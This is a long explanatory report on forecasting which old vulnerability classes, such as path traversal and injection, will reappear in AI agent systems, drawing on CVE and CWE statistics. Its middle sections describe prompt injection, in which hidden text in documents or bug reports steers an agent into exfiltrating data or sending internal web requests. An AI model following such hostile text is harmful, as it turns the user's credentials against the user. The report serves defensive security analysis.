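# Forecasting which legacy vulnerability classes will reappear in AI agent systems

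## Vulnerability classes, computing platforms and AI agents

A vulnerability class is a group of security flaws that share one cause. In path traversal, one of the older classes, a program that should stay inside one directory accepts a file path containing "..", which means "one directory up", and follows it to files outside. Web servers had this flaw in the 1990s. In December 2025 it turned up in mcp-server-git, a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets AI agents work with repositories, the folders in which the Git version-control system keeps a project and its history. An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs the model in a loop, lets it call functions, programs or services, known as tools, and returns the results.

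Developers could restrict mcp-server-git to a single repository when starting it, but the server did not check whether the paths in later requests lay inside that repository. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a request for "../another-repo/.git", which leads to a neighbouring project. The mistake has nothing to do with artificial intelligence, and programmers had long known to prevent it by working out where a path really leads before using it.

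Injection, races between a check and an action, and misuse of a trusted program's authority have also each returned on one computing platform after another. The forecasting question is whether this history can help predict which classes will appear next in AI agents. A useful forecast has to be specific enough that it could be proved wrong. It might predict a class's share of reports, which is the number of records of that class in a year divided by the total for that year. It might also predict the defence lag, which is the time from the first public account of a class to a given stage of defence against it.

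### One flaw and its records

Security researchers distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of numbered weakness types. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in software or hardware that can, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns public numbers to individual vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in an actual product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

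The flaw in mcp-server-git has the number CVE-2025-68145. GitHub, a code-hosting company and one of many organisations that the programme authorises to assign numbers, reserved this one on 15 December 2025 and published the CVE record two days later. That record, the CVE Program's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), lists the affected versions (all those before 2025.12.17), describes the missing check and the repair, and gives a severity score and a link to further information. It also carries the label CWE-22, the catalogue's number for path traversal. The programme's rules ordinarily require each record to state the type or cause of the flaw, and they recommend using a CWE label to do so.

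A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, and a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. For example, mcp-server-git has had two vulnerabilities of the same class, path traversal. In February 2026 GitHub published a notice of the second, found in the tool that adds files to a planned change; OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) reproduces the notice. The CWE arranges its entries in levels, from very abstract "pillars" down to variants specific to one programming language, and it reserves the word "class" for one of the abstract levels. Most security writing uses the term more loosely, so "vulnerability class" can mean SQL injection alone or the whole family of injection flaws.

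An advisory is a notice that a vendor or package host publishes to tell users about a vulnerability. GitHub's advisory on CVE-2025-68145 appeared within an hour of the CVE record. The copy in CIRCL's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025) lists 2025.12.18 as the version to install, while the CVE record has 2025.12.17. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity, product and CWE data to CVE records, but for this flaw NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* shows only GitHub's CWE label and GitHub's score of 6.4 out of 10 (medium) under the current scoring system. *CVE-2025-68145*, a page from the security company Intruder, also lists a score of 9.1 (critical) under an older version of the system. Even a simple, well-documented flaw can therefore have two severities, and anyone who counts records by severity has to choose between them.

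### The platforms

A platform here means a setting in which many programs share the same arrangement of users, permissions and connections. Seven platforms matter for the comparison, and each exposed something that attackers could not reach before.

- Time-sharing systems, from the 1960s, let many people use one computer at once, which exposed each person's files, and the operating system itself, to the other users.
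- Networked Unix machines and personal computers exposed the programs running on them to strangers who had no account there.
- The web let any visitor send input to the databases behind a site, and let a hostile page run code in the browser of somebody who was logged in elsewhere.
- Mobile phones put apps from unknown developers next to a person's messages, contacts and location.
- Cloud services moved the controls of whole machines and data stores onto the internet, where one leaked key or one wrong setting could open them.
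- Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money, exposed their code to anyone who cared to read it and call it, and victims could rarely reverse a theft.
- AI agents expose a component that takes in text from almost anybody and selects actions, which other software then carries out with a user's permissions.

The platforms overlap. An agent may run on a cloud service, receive instructions from a phone and fetch pages from the web, and it inherits the ordinary vulnerabilities of all three.

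### How data moves through an agent

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to tools and data through servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

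Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in the protocol. The host is the application that the user has open, such as a code editor. It connects to the model, keeps the full conversation and enforces rules about consent. For each server, the host runs a separate client that handles messages to and from that server. A server offers tools and may be a process on the user's machine or a remote service. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to see the whole conversation or look into other servers.

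Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on a public project page. The developer writes the request, and the host application runs under the developer's account. Before passing the request to the model, the host adds instructions from the application's maker and tool descriptions from whoever wrote the tool servers. The prompt can therefore contain text from several parties before the agent does anything. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

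All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. The model has no permissions of its own. It produces text, and the host acts on that text. Current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction.

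To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and a set of arguments, here perhaps the address of the bug report, and the client sends them to the server. The arguments may contain words from anyone whose text was in the prompt, but the request usually carries the developer's credentials and therefore the developer's permissions. The fields that MCP requires in every request identify the protocol version, the client software and its capabilities, but not the person whose text led the model to make the call.

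Some hosts stop at this point for approval. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the arguments first. In the current version, a server can also interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. Approval covers the call as it appeared on the screen. If something changes before the system acts, the result is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, the general term for a flaw in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used.

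The tool server then carries out the request. A local server runs with the permissions of the account that started it, which can be broad. He et al. describe a second flaw in mcp-server-git, a command injection that let an attacker run commands with the privileges of the server process, which typically had access to the developer's files and credentials. Permission that applies to every request a program makes, whoever prompted it, is called ambient authority. It seems to be common among MCP servers. *AgentBound* (2025) cites earlier research that found they often have more privileges than they need. The protocol's maintainers had warned in Model Context Protocol (2025) that tools amount to arbitrary code execution.

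A remote server adds another set of permissions if it holds its own credentials for other services. It can then become a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. The project's security guidance (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes the confused deputy problem for servers that pass requests on to third parties.

The client passes the result back to the model. In the example, the result is the bug report, written by a stranger with no permissions on the developer's machine. But it enters the same stream of text as the developer's request, and the model's next tool call will again use the developer's credentials. The loop repeats until the task is done.

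Memory carries data from one turn of the loop to later ones. The host keeps the conversation, and many agents also save notes for future sessions. MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server that needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, the identifier is only a name under the specification, which recommends checking the caller's authorisation every time. An agent can also save a sentence from the stranger's report in its notes and read it back weeks later, in a session with different tools and permissions, when the developer has no reason to think of the report.

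### Literal and structural recurrence

An old vulnerability class can recur in an agent system in two ways. In a literal recurrence, the same coding flaw reappears in the ordinary software around the model. In a structural recurrence, the same cause appears in a new form, with the model itself as the flawed component. A practical way to tell them apart is to replace the model with a short script that sends the same tool calls. If the flaw remains, the recurrence is literal.

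CVE-2025-68145 is a literal recurrence, because a script that requested "../another-repo/.git" from mcp-server-git would have escaped the permitted repository just as a model would. As He and colleagues observe, attackers can exploit server bugs in general without any language model taking part. Such cases are common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention software related to language models. SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s, appeared 11 times among the labels, and the study found no code-level weakness that was new to such systems.

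A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, is an example of the structural kind. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that hidden prompts could make Copilot send out sensitive data (CVE-2025-32711). In SQL injection, a database runs an attacker's data as a command. Here the model played the database's role by following instructions hidden in data, whereas a script in its place would not have treated a sentence in a document as an instruction.

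Some attacks combine the two. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines cases in which an attacker's text leads an agent to send web requests from inside a company's systems, an old web flaw called server-side request forgery. The structural part is that the model follows the attacker's text, and the literal part is that the tool will contact any address. Fixing the tool blocks this attack but leaves the model just as vulnerable to other hostile text.

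Forecasts of literal recurrence can draw on vulnerability records. Each record has a product, a date and usually a CWE label, so forecasters can count reports of a class on earlier platforms and then in agent software, and project its share of reports. The remedies mostly exist already, so the defence lag depends largely on how fast developers adopt them.

Vulnerability records are a much poorer guide to structural recurrence. Shifat and colleagues found that a CWE label identifies the defect in the code but not the attack's route through the model, so a combined attack may look like an ordinary web flaw in the statistics. The CVE rules also advise against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, so an attack that gets past a prompt-injection filter may never receive a CVE number. Evidence of structural recurrence therefore has to come from experiments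 on models, from incidents, and from an argument that the old cause is present in the new component.

That argument can be contentious even for the best-known case. David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because databases have a complete remedy (queries that keep commands and data apart) and language models may never get one. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The choice of comparison affects the forecast. Someone who reasons from SQL injection will expect an eventual complete fix, while someone who accepts David C's view can realistically hope only to limit how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. David C's argument depends on how current models process text, so a model design that separated instructions from data would weaken it.

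## What vulnerability records show, and how forecasts drawn from them turned out

Security researchers have counted CVE records by class since the 2000s, and some used the counts to predict which classes would grow. Predictions from 2007 and 2010 are now old enough to check. Their accuracy gives some idea of how far to trust a forecast of literal recurrence in agents, which would start from the same kind of data.

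### From a flaw to a labelled record

A flaw enters the statistics only if somebody examines the product, notices the flaw and reports it, and an organisation such as GitHub then decides that the report merits a CVE number. That organisation also writes the description and usually picks the CWE label. In the 2000s, MITRE wrote the descriptions, and NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, later added product names and a CWE label (Neuhaus and Zimmermann, *Security Trend Analysis with CVE Topic Models*, 2010).

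NIST's analysts had only 19 labels to choose from on their form, although the catalogue already held more than 700 types. Steven Christey of MITRE told Neuhaus and Zimmermann that nobody would want to train people to use the whole catalogue. A flaw that matched none of the 19 could end up with a related label or no label.

The weakness labels on vulnerability records are still uncertain. MITRE drew on 39,080 records for the 2025 edition of its annual ranking, the CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Before producing the ranking, MITRE's team searched for records whose descriptions suggested a different label from the one assigned, and found 9,468 (24%) from 281 organisations (MITRE, 2025). Many of those labels may have been right, because the search used an imperfect keyword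 list. The team still thought them doubtful enough to recheck, and for the first time it used suggestions from a language model to do so.

### Share and average annual growth

Two simple formulas underlie most of the trends that researchers report. If n(y) of the N(y) records in year y belong to a class, then:

share of reports: s(y) = n(y) ÷ N(y)

average annual growth over k years: g = (s(y + k) ÷ s(y))^(1/k) − 1

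The growth rate is the constant yearly change that would turn the first share into the last. The shares can come from MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, a 2007 report by Steven Christey and Robert Martin that covers 18,809 records from 2001 to 2006.

SQL injection accounted for 6 of 1,432 records in 2001 (0.42%) and 944 of 6,944 in 2006 (13.6%). Its share grew about 32-fold in five years, doubling each year on average. The number of SQL injection records grew faster, by an average of 175% a year, because the total number of records also grew, by 37% a year.

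A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. From 2001 to 2006, annual records of this class rose from 279 to 541, or 14% a year, while their share fell from 19.5% to 7.8%, or 17% a year. A team that had to repair overflows therefore faced nearly twice as many new ones in 2006 as in 2001, even though the share alone would have suggested that the class was declining.

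The table gives the same calculation for other classes in the report. In cross-site scripting, a website shows other visitors an attacker's text, which their browsers run as code. In PHP remote file inclusion, a site written in PHP loads and runs a file from an attacker's server. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend.

| Class | Records in 2001 (share) | Records in 2006 (share) | Average annual change in share |
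|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 6 (0.4%) | 944 (13.6%) | +101% |
| Cross-site scripting | 31 (2.2%) | 1,282 (18.5%) | +54% |
| PHP remote file inclusion | 1 (0.1%) | 913 (13.1%) | +185% |
| Buffer overflow | 279 (19.5%) | 541 (7.8%) | −17% |
| Path traversal | 127 (8.9%) | 315 (4.5%) | −13% |
| Shell command injection | 55 (3.8%) | 29 (0.4%) | −36% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 0 | 5 (0.1%) | undefined |

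Simply extending these rates produces poor forecasts. If SQL injection's share had kept doubling after 2006, it would have reached 109% of all records by 2009. Its growth had nearly stopped by the time Christey and Martin published, since the share was already 12.9% in 2005, but a five-year average doesn't show that slowdown.

The average growth rate is also sensitive to small starting numbers. If analysts had classed two more records from 2001 as SQL injection, the rate would be 89% instead of 101%. The rate can't be calculated for a class that starts at zero, as cross-site request forgery did and as classes new to a platform usually do.

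### Counting without fixed labels

Neuhaus and Zimmermann used a topic model to look for trends that a fixed set of 19 labels might hide. They ran it on the descriptions in 39,393 records, which covered everything up to the end of 2009. The model ignores word order and assigns each word in a description to one of a set number of topics, based on which words tend to occur together. The researchers started with 40 topics, merged those that overlapped to get 28, and named most of them by hand.

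A record can belong partly to several topics. For example, one description of an overflow in a Unix password program had 18 words left after the researchers removed common ones. The model assigned 12 of them to a topic about gaining privileges, four to buffer overflows and two to topics unrelated to the flaw. The record therefore counted as 67% privilege escalation and 22% buffer overflow. The researchers averaged these fractions over each year's records to get each topic's share, then calculated growth from those shares with the formula above.

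The results broadly agreed with MITRE's. Buffer overflows fell from 19% of the total in 2000 to 8% in 2006, then rose to 11% in 2009. SQL injection rose from 1% to a peak of 17% in 2008, then fell to 10% the next year. Because the two studies sorted the records very differently, their agreement suggests that the main trends were real features of the database, although a bias in what people report would affect both studies equally.

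MITRE's figure for cross-site request forgery in 2006 was below 0.1% of records, while the topic model's was 1.8%. The lower figure is more credible given the researchers' own check, which compared the model's topic assignments with the CWE labels of records that had them. Of the labelled records that the model assigned to SQL injection, 98% carried the matching label. For cross-site request forgery only 25% did, and neither "cross-site" nor "forgery" was among the topic's ten most frequent words. The model seems to have included many unrelated records in that topic. For buffer overflows the match was 60%, partly because many descriptions mention "a long argument" or a crash without naming the overflow that caused it.

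### Rankings and what they rank

Later evidence about the size of each class comes mainly from the CWE Top 25. As of 2019, MITRE scored each weakness by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measured how many records carried the weakness's label, relative to the most and least common labels, and the other measured the average severity of those records. Cardoso Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, found that severity hardly affected the score, although the formula appears to treat frequency and severity equally.

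Researchers applied the official formula to the 17,308 records that the NVD had published for 2019 and built a ranking of every possible length, from one entry to 124. Rankings based on frequency alone never differed from these by more than three entries, and at a length of 20 they contained exactly the same weaknesses. Rankings based on severity alone differed from the official ones by as many as 23 entries. Only one of the ten most severe weaknesses made the official top 20.

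This happens because a few labels have a very large number of records and most have hardly any, whereas average severities lie fairly close together. Suppose the most common label has 1,000 records and a severity of 0.6, and another has 100 records and a severity of 0.9. Ignoring the small correction for the rarest label, the first scores 60 and the second 9. Cardoso Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the frequency twice before multiplying it by severity, which shrinks the differences between labels. With the severities unchanged, the second label would then score about 71 and overtake the first.

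*A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* (Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues, 2021) used a corrected measure of this kind to examine ten years of data. A follow-up, *Critical Software Security Weaknesses* (Gueye, Cardoso Galhardo and Bojanova, 2023), extended the history and looked more closely at the injection and memory corruption families. The bias in the official formula makes the Top 25 a seriously flawed guide to which classes are most dangerous, but it also means the list can serve as a rough ranking by number of records, which is useful for checking forecasts of frequency.

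In the 2019 CWE Top 25, memory buffer bounds errors ranked first and cross-site scripting second, according to Bitdefender's *25 Most Dangerous Software Errors List Shows SQL Injections Dropping in Frequency* (2019). Fifteen weaknesses, including cross-site request forgery and several memory errors, appeared in every list from 2019 to 2023. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) treats their persistence as a sign that developers need more focused training.

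Cross-site scripting led MITRE's 2025 Top 25 list, followed by SQL injection and cross-site request forgery. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that missing authorisation rose five places to fourth and that out-of-bounds writes, which occur in classic buffer overflows, ranked fifth. The rest of the top ten were path traversal, two other memory errors, operating-system command injection and code injection. This was still the latest edition at the end of October 2026, with no successor announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

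Comparing 2019 with 2025 requires care because MITRE changed how it counts records. In earlier years it added the records of many specific labels to those of a broader parent label. In 2025 it counted records under the labels they already had. For example, the label for improper privilege management had 219 records in 2025, but MITRE (2025) calculated that it would have had 633 if all the records of its more specific relatives had been included. That would probably have kept it in the Top 25.

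The general memory-buffer label ranked first in the 2019 Top 25 but was absent from the 2025 list. MITRE (2025) links its fall to the same change of method. Memory errors were still common in 2025, when three more specific memory labels ranked in the top ten. A forecaster who had followed only the general label would have wrongly recorded that the class had disappeared.

### How the forecasts turned out

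Christey and Martin made one clear prediction, about cross-site request forgery. Neuhaus and Zimmermann summarised their findings in the style of a weather forecast, with a line for each group of flaws, and wrote that they were confident the trends would continue. The table shows how both predictions compared with the later rankings.

| Forecast | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery will rise once researchers look for it (2007) | In every ranking from 2019 to 2023; third in 2025 | Came true, within 12 years |
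| Cross-site scripting and SQL injection will stay strong and rise (2010) | First and second in 2025 | Came true over 15 years, though not steadily |
| Buffer overflows will level off after their decline (2010) | Memory-buffer errors first in 2019; three memory errors in the top ten in 2025 | Right that the decline was over; did not foresee first place |
| Format-string flaws will decline steeply (2010) | Absent from the top ten in 2025 | Probably right, but an easy test |
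| PHP flaws will decline (2010) | No comparable entry | Cannot be scored |
| Flaws in application servers will rise steeply (2010) | No comparable entry | No sign that it came true |

The forecast about cross-site request forgery is the most impressive because the database contained almost no evidence for it, with only five records of the class in 2006. Christey and Martin relied instead on security specialists who tested web applications under contract and regularly found the flaw. Automated tools had trouble detecting it, and researchers who worked without a contract were apparently not looking for it. Christey and Martin therefore expected reports to increase significantly if those researchers took an interest.

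The forecast still had weaknesses. It gave no date or figure, and it was conditional, so if the reports had failed to appear, a defender could always have replied that researchers had not yet begun to look. Neuhaus and Zimmermann thought in 2010 that the class was "probably already stirring", but they were relying on their unreliable topic, and even that had shrunk by 17.6% in the most recent year. The rise certainly came at some point before the 2019 list. The prediction would not have helped a vendor in 2007 decide whether to spend money on the problem that year or ten years later.

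Whether the forecast for SQL injection held up depends on when one checks. The topic model's figure for the class fell by 39.6% between 2008 and 2009, just before the paper forecast a rise. In 2019 Bitdefender still described the class as dropping in frequency, but by 2025 it stood second in the ranking. The paper had forecast in one line that the class would "remain strong" and that it would rise every year, and the first forecast was the safer one.

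Buffer overflows are the clearest example of the danger of extending a trend too far. If their share had kept falling by 17% a year after 2006, it would have been about 0.7% in 2019. Instead, memory-buffer errors ranked first on that year's list. The comparison is imperfect because the 2019 label also absorbed some more specific ones, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. Neuhaus and Zimmermann had noticed the decline reverse, with a 37.7% rise in the last year of their data, and forecast a plateau. *Memory Errors: The Past, the Present, and the Future?*, a survey of the field by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, notes that attackers had been exploiting such errors for over 25 years.

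Other declines proved temporary too. By 2006, shell command injection had shrunk to 0.4% of records, and path traversal's share had halved. Christey and Martin wrote that they could not tell whether software had improved or researchers had lost interest. Both classes were in the top ten in 2025, so developers had probably not solved either problem in 2006.

By contrast, PHP remote file inclusion, the fastest-growing class in the 2007 data, was in steep decline within three years. It had jumped from 96 records in 2005 to 913 in 2006, which Christey and Martin connected with criminals who used the flaw to take over web servers and build networks of hijacked machines. Neuhaus and Zimmermann's closest topic, arbitrary code execution through PHP, fell from 11% of records in 2006 to 2% in 2009. They suggested that the end of support for PHP 4 in August 2007 had helped by pushing website operators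 to a more secure version.

The forecast for application servers, the programs that host business applications on the web, is the clearest miss. The paper called them probably "the next big thing" for years to come, based on an 83.2% rise in a single year. But when the authors ran the model on only the part of each description that names the cause, the topic stood at 3% in both 2000 and 2009. The forecast was also about a kind of product, while later rankings sort flaws by cause, so a surge in one product category could have occurred without showing up in them.

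The paper also gives conflicting figures for format-string flaws, which let an outsider's text control how a program formats its output. Their yearly share falls from 2% in 2000 to 1% in 2009, but the table of average changes gives a rise of 1.9% a year for the same period. At least one of those figures must be wrong, though the forecast of a decline seems to have held.

A much cruder method would have done well. Somebody in 2007 could have ignored all the trends and predicted that the five largest classes of 2006 would still be near the top in 2025. Those were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, PHP remote file inclusion, buffer overflows and path traversal. Four of the five were still near the top in 2025, if we use out-of-bounds writes as a proxy for buffer overflows. The method would have missed cross-site request forgery and any class that did not exist yet. But it is a hard baseline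 to beat, and anyone proposing a more elaborate forecast for agents ought to show that it can do better.

### The surge of 2026

Forecasting the number of records in a class, rather than its share, also requires forecasting the total across all classes. For some years that seemed feasible. The total was 17,308 for 2019, and the 2025 Top 25 drew on 39,080 records, about a year's worth. That is growth of roughly 14.5% a year, and another year at that rate would have brought the total to about 45,000.

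The actual total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, according to the technology news site Clubic. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI. Participants in a forum held by the CVE Program in July had already said that higher volumes were adding work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning numbers and repairing the flaws (CVE Program, 2026). They also stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk.

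The surge affects shares as well as counts. If the total doubles, a class with the same number of records as before loses half its share. AI tools may also find some classes more easily than others. If so, the mix of classes in 2026 will partly reflect what the tools are good at finding, and a class could appear to rise or fall between 2025 and 2026 even if developers were making the same mistakes as before.

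### Biases in the records

Ease of discovery has shaped the data before. In 2006 a beginner could test a website for SQL injection by typing an apostrophe into a form, and for cross-site scripting by typing a one-line script. Inexperienced programmers were also publishing many free web applications, some with few or no users. Christey and Martin thought these easy targets were probably a major reason web flaws rose in the statistics. A class of flaw that takes experts weeks to find will have fewer records, however common it is.

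Vulnerability counts depend just as much on who looks for the flaws. Christey and Martin separated out the records that had advisories from operating-system makers. In 2006, buffer overflows made up 16.1% of these records and about 6% of all others, while SQL injection made up 1.6% and about 16%. The software also differs, since many operating-system components use no database. But integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its allotted space, ranked second in the operating-system advisories and only eighth overall. Christey and Martin attributed this to expert researchers, who tend to examine widely used programs and had become interested in that flaw.

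One researcher's interests can affect the number of recorded flaws in a class. Christey and Martin recalled that in 2004 and 2005 at least one researcher at a Linux distribution regularly looked for symbolic-link flaws, in which a program follows a file-system shortcut that an attacker has planted. Operating-system advisories produced 51 records of the class in 2005 and 20 in 2006. The drop may have nothing to do with that researcher, but with only a few dozen records, nobody can rule out a connection. Young platforms also have few records, so the same caution applies to any early count of agent flaws.

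Many records are too vague to show the cause. In 2006, 26.8% of the operating-system advisories could not be classified for this reason. The share was 43% for closed-source vendors and 8% for open-source vendors. Given that gap, Christey and Martin doubted that any other difference between the two groups meant much. Some labels also mix causes with effects. An integer overflow often leads to a buffer overflow, and analysts may record only the buffer overflow. Dates can be wrong too. In the data Neuhaus and Zimmermann used, 7.7% of all vulnerabilities had a disclosure date of 31 December, about 28 times what an even spread would give, so they grouped records by whole years.

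The way labels develop most distorts the counts for new vulnerability classes. Christey and Martin explained that their team named a flaw type only after noticing enough reports of it, then searched older descriptions for keywords. Early reports were easy to miss because researchers had not yet settled on a term for the flaw. Counts for the first years of a new class are therefore likely to be too low, and part of the later growth in those counts may come from people starting to use the name.

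MITRE gave prompt injection its own label, CWE-1427, in version 4.16 of the catalogue, which it announced together with the 2024 Top 25. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a record published in February 2025 for the software-development platform GitLab, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Before the label existed, analysts had to file such flaws under other labels, so a search for CWE-1427 will miss any that nobody relabelled.

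In April 2026 NIST decided to enrich only some records in the NVD. The rest keep only the label, if any, that the reporting organisation chose. These labels may be no worse, since the reporting organisation often knows the product better. But a series that used NIST's labels before April and reporting organisations' labels afterwards would change its source in the same year that the total more than doubled. It is probably safest to use the reporting organisation's label for the whole period and count unlabelled records separately.

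### What CWE 5.0 changes

MITRE released version 5.0 of the catalogue on 28 October 2026. It has 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, and a new data format that breaks some existing tools. For users who cannot switch yet, MITRE published a parallel version, 4.21, in the old format. The most useful additions for counting records let MITRE specify which aspects of a flaw an entry describes, such as the behaviour or the resource involved, and mark two labels as overlapping. These additions should make it easier to decide which labels to group into one class.

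According to MITRE's list of changes, the release also withdrew three labels: insecure temporary files, unchecked error conditions and insufficient session expiration. Analysts will presumably file such flaws under other labels, so a fall in the count for any of the three after October 2026 will not be evidence that the flaw has become less common in software.

The main change for AI had come six months earlier. In April 2026, version 4.20 introduced a view, a way of grouping existing entries, for products that use or support AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 weaknesses there. Thirteen are ordinary software flaws, including path traversal, command injection, missing authorisation and running with unnecessary privileges. Only four are specific to AI:

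- failing to detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system
- failing to check the output of a generative model properly
- building prompts in a way that lets the model confuse a user's input with the developer's instructions, which is the label for prompt injection
- running a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs

Version 5.0 lets entries describe the stages of an AI product's life at which a weakness arises, and it adds examples to the prompt-injection entry. It adds no weaknesses to the four in the AI-specific group, but it changes which flaws are in the group of ordinary ones. MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI systems are still hard to separate from the underlying weaknesses, and says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from flaws found in most kinds of software.

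CWE-1427 is also a broad label. It covers prompt injection whether the hostile text comes from a web page, a tool description or an agent's own saved notes, so even a reliable count of its records would not show which route was growing.

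## Injection, from shell commands and SQL to prompts

SQL injection and cross-site scripting, the top two entries in MITRE's 2025 ranking, have the same cause as the much older flaw of shell command injection. A program joins its own commands to text from somebody else and sends the combined string to an interpreter, which is software that carries out commands written as text. The interpreter identifies the commands only from the characters in the string, so anyone who controls part of the string may be able to change what it treats as a command.

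### One query, step by step

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. The site's code contains a query in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and pastes the visitor's text into it. A visitor who types Austen produces this query:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

The database analyses the text before it looks anything up. It recognises SELECT, FROM and WHERE as parts of a command, and it treats whatever stands between the quotation marks as a value to search for. A second visitor then types O'Brien:

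```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
```

The value now ends at the apostrophe. The database treats O as the author's whole name and tries to parse Brien, which should be data, as part of the SQL command. This causes an error. An attacker exploits this deliberately by putting valid SQL after the apostrophe.

A prepared statement, or parameterised query, prevents this by sending the command and the data separately. The program first sends the query with a placeholder:

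```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The database parses this text and fixes the structure of the query, which has one table, one column to return and one comparison with a value to be supplied later. The program then sends O'Brien as that value. Because parsing is already finished, the database treats the apostrophe as an ordinary character when it compares O'Brien with the names in the author column.

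Prepared statements have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name or sort direction, which the database must know in advance. Developers who let visitors choose these have to make their code select from a fixed list. A prepared statement also doesn't check that a value is correct, so a query that records a payment to the wrong account will still run.

### Shells, databases and browsers

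On Unix systems the interpreter was often the shell, the program that reads typed commands. It gives special meanings to certain characters, called metacharacters. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another. Some early web programs passed the contents of forms to the shell, so a visitor's semicolon had the same effect as one typed by the administrator. One was phf, a phone-book search that came with early web servers. It disabled other dangerous characters first but omitted the newline, which also ends a command. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that responds to security incidents, warned about it in 1996. A more reliable fix is to start the intended program directly and give it a list of separate arguments, so that no shell reads the text.

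Jeff Forristal published the first description of SQL injection in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998, under the name rain.forest.puppy. In cross-site scripting, the interpreter is another visitor's browser, and the special characters include the angle brackets that mark code in a web page. Websites can use output encoding, which replaces each bracket with a sequence that the browser displays as a bracket but does not treat as code. Output encoding is harder to get right than a prepared statement because scripts and links need different encoding from the body of a page. Format-string flaws and PHP file inclusion follow a similar pattern.

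### Ten years of the same mistakes

Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012), in *Have things changed now?*, examined whether a decade of advice to developers had made web applications safer. They collected 39,081 NVD records from 1998 to 2009, dropped 1,301 that had no disclosure date, and found 5,413 cross-site scripting flaws and 4,825 SQL injection flaws among the rest. They expected reports of each class to follow a bell curve, starting slowly, rising steeply as attackers studied the flaw, and falling as developers adopted the remedies. Reports did rise steeply between 2004 and 2006, but the number in 2009 was still about the same as in 2006.

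The researchers tested whether developers had dealt with the easy flaws and left only difficult ones, using published examples of attacks on 2,632 of the flaws. They classed an example as complex if it showed signs of an attempt to get past a filter, such as encoded characters or an odd mixture of capitals and small letters. Most examples showed no such signs, and the complex share grew only slightly for SQL injection and not significantly for cross-site scripting. However, a simple example does not prove that the site had no filter, because people who report a flaw only need to show that it exists, and many examples had a placeholder where the attack would go.

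The steady flow of reports came from a growing number of applications, most of which had only one report. SQL injection shifted towards less popular programs, possibly because the makers of well-known ones had learned to prevent it. Cross-site scripting showed no such shift, and it also took longer to find. In the ten most affected open-source applications, flaws present since the first release took an average of 2 years to find for SQL injection and 4.33 years for cross-site scripting. Scholte and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of places a developer has to protect. It is easier to find all the code that queries a database than all the code that writes text to a page.

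They also found that applications with one of the two flaws tended not to have the other, and suggested that developers were guarding against SQL injection while neglecting cross-site scripting. The correlation is probably an artefact of the sample, which appears to contain only applications with at least one of the flaws. Any application in it without cross-site scripting must therefore have SQL injection, which by itself produces a negative correlation.

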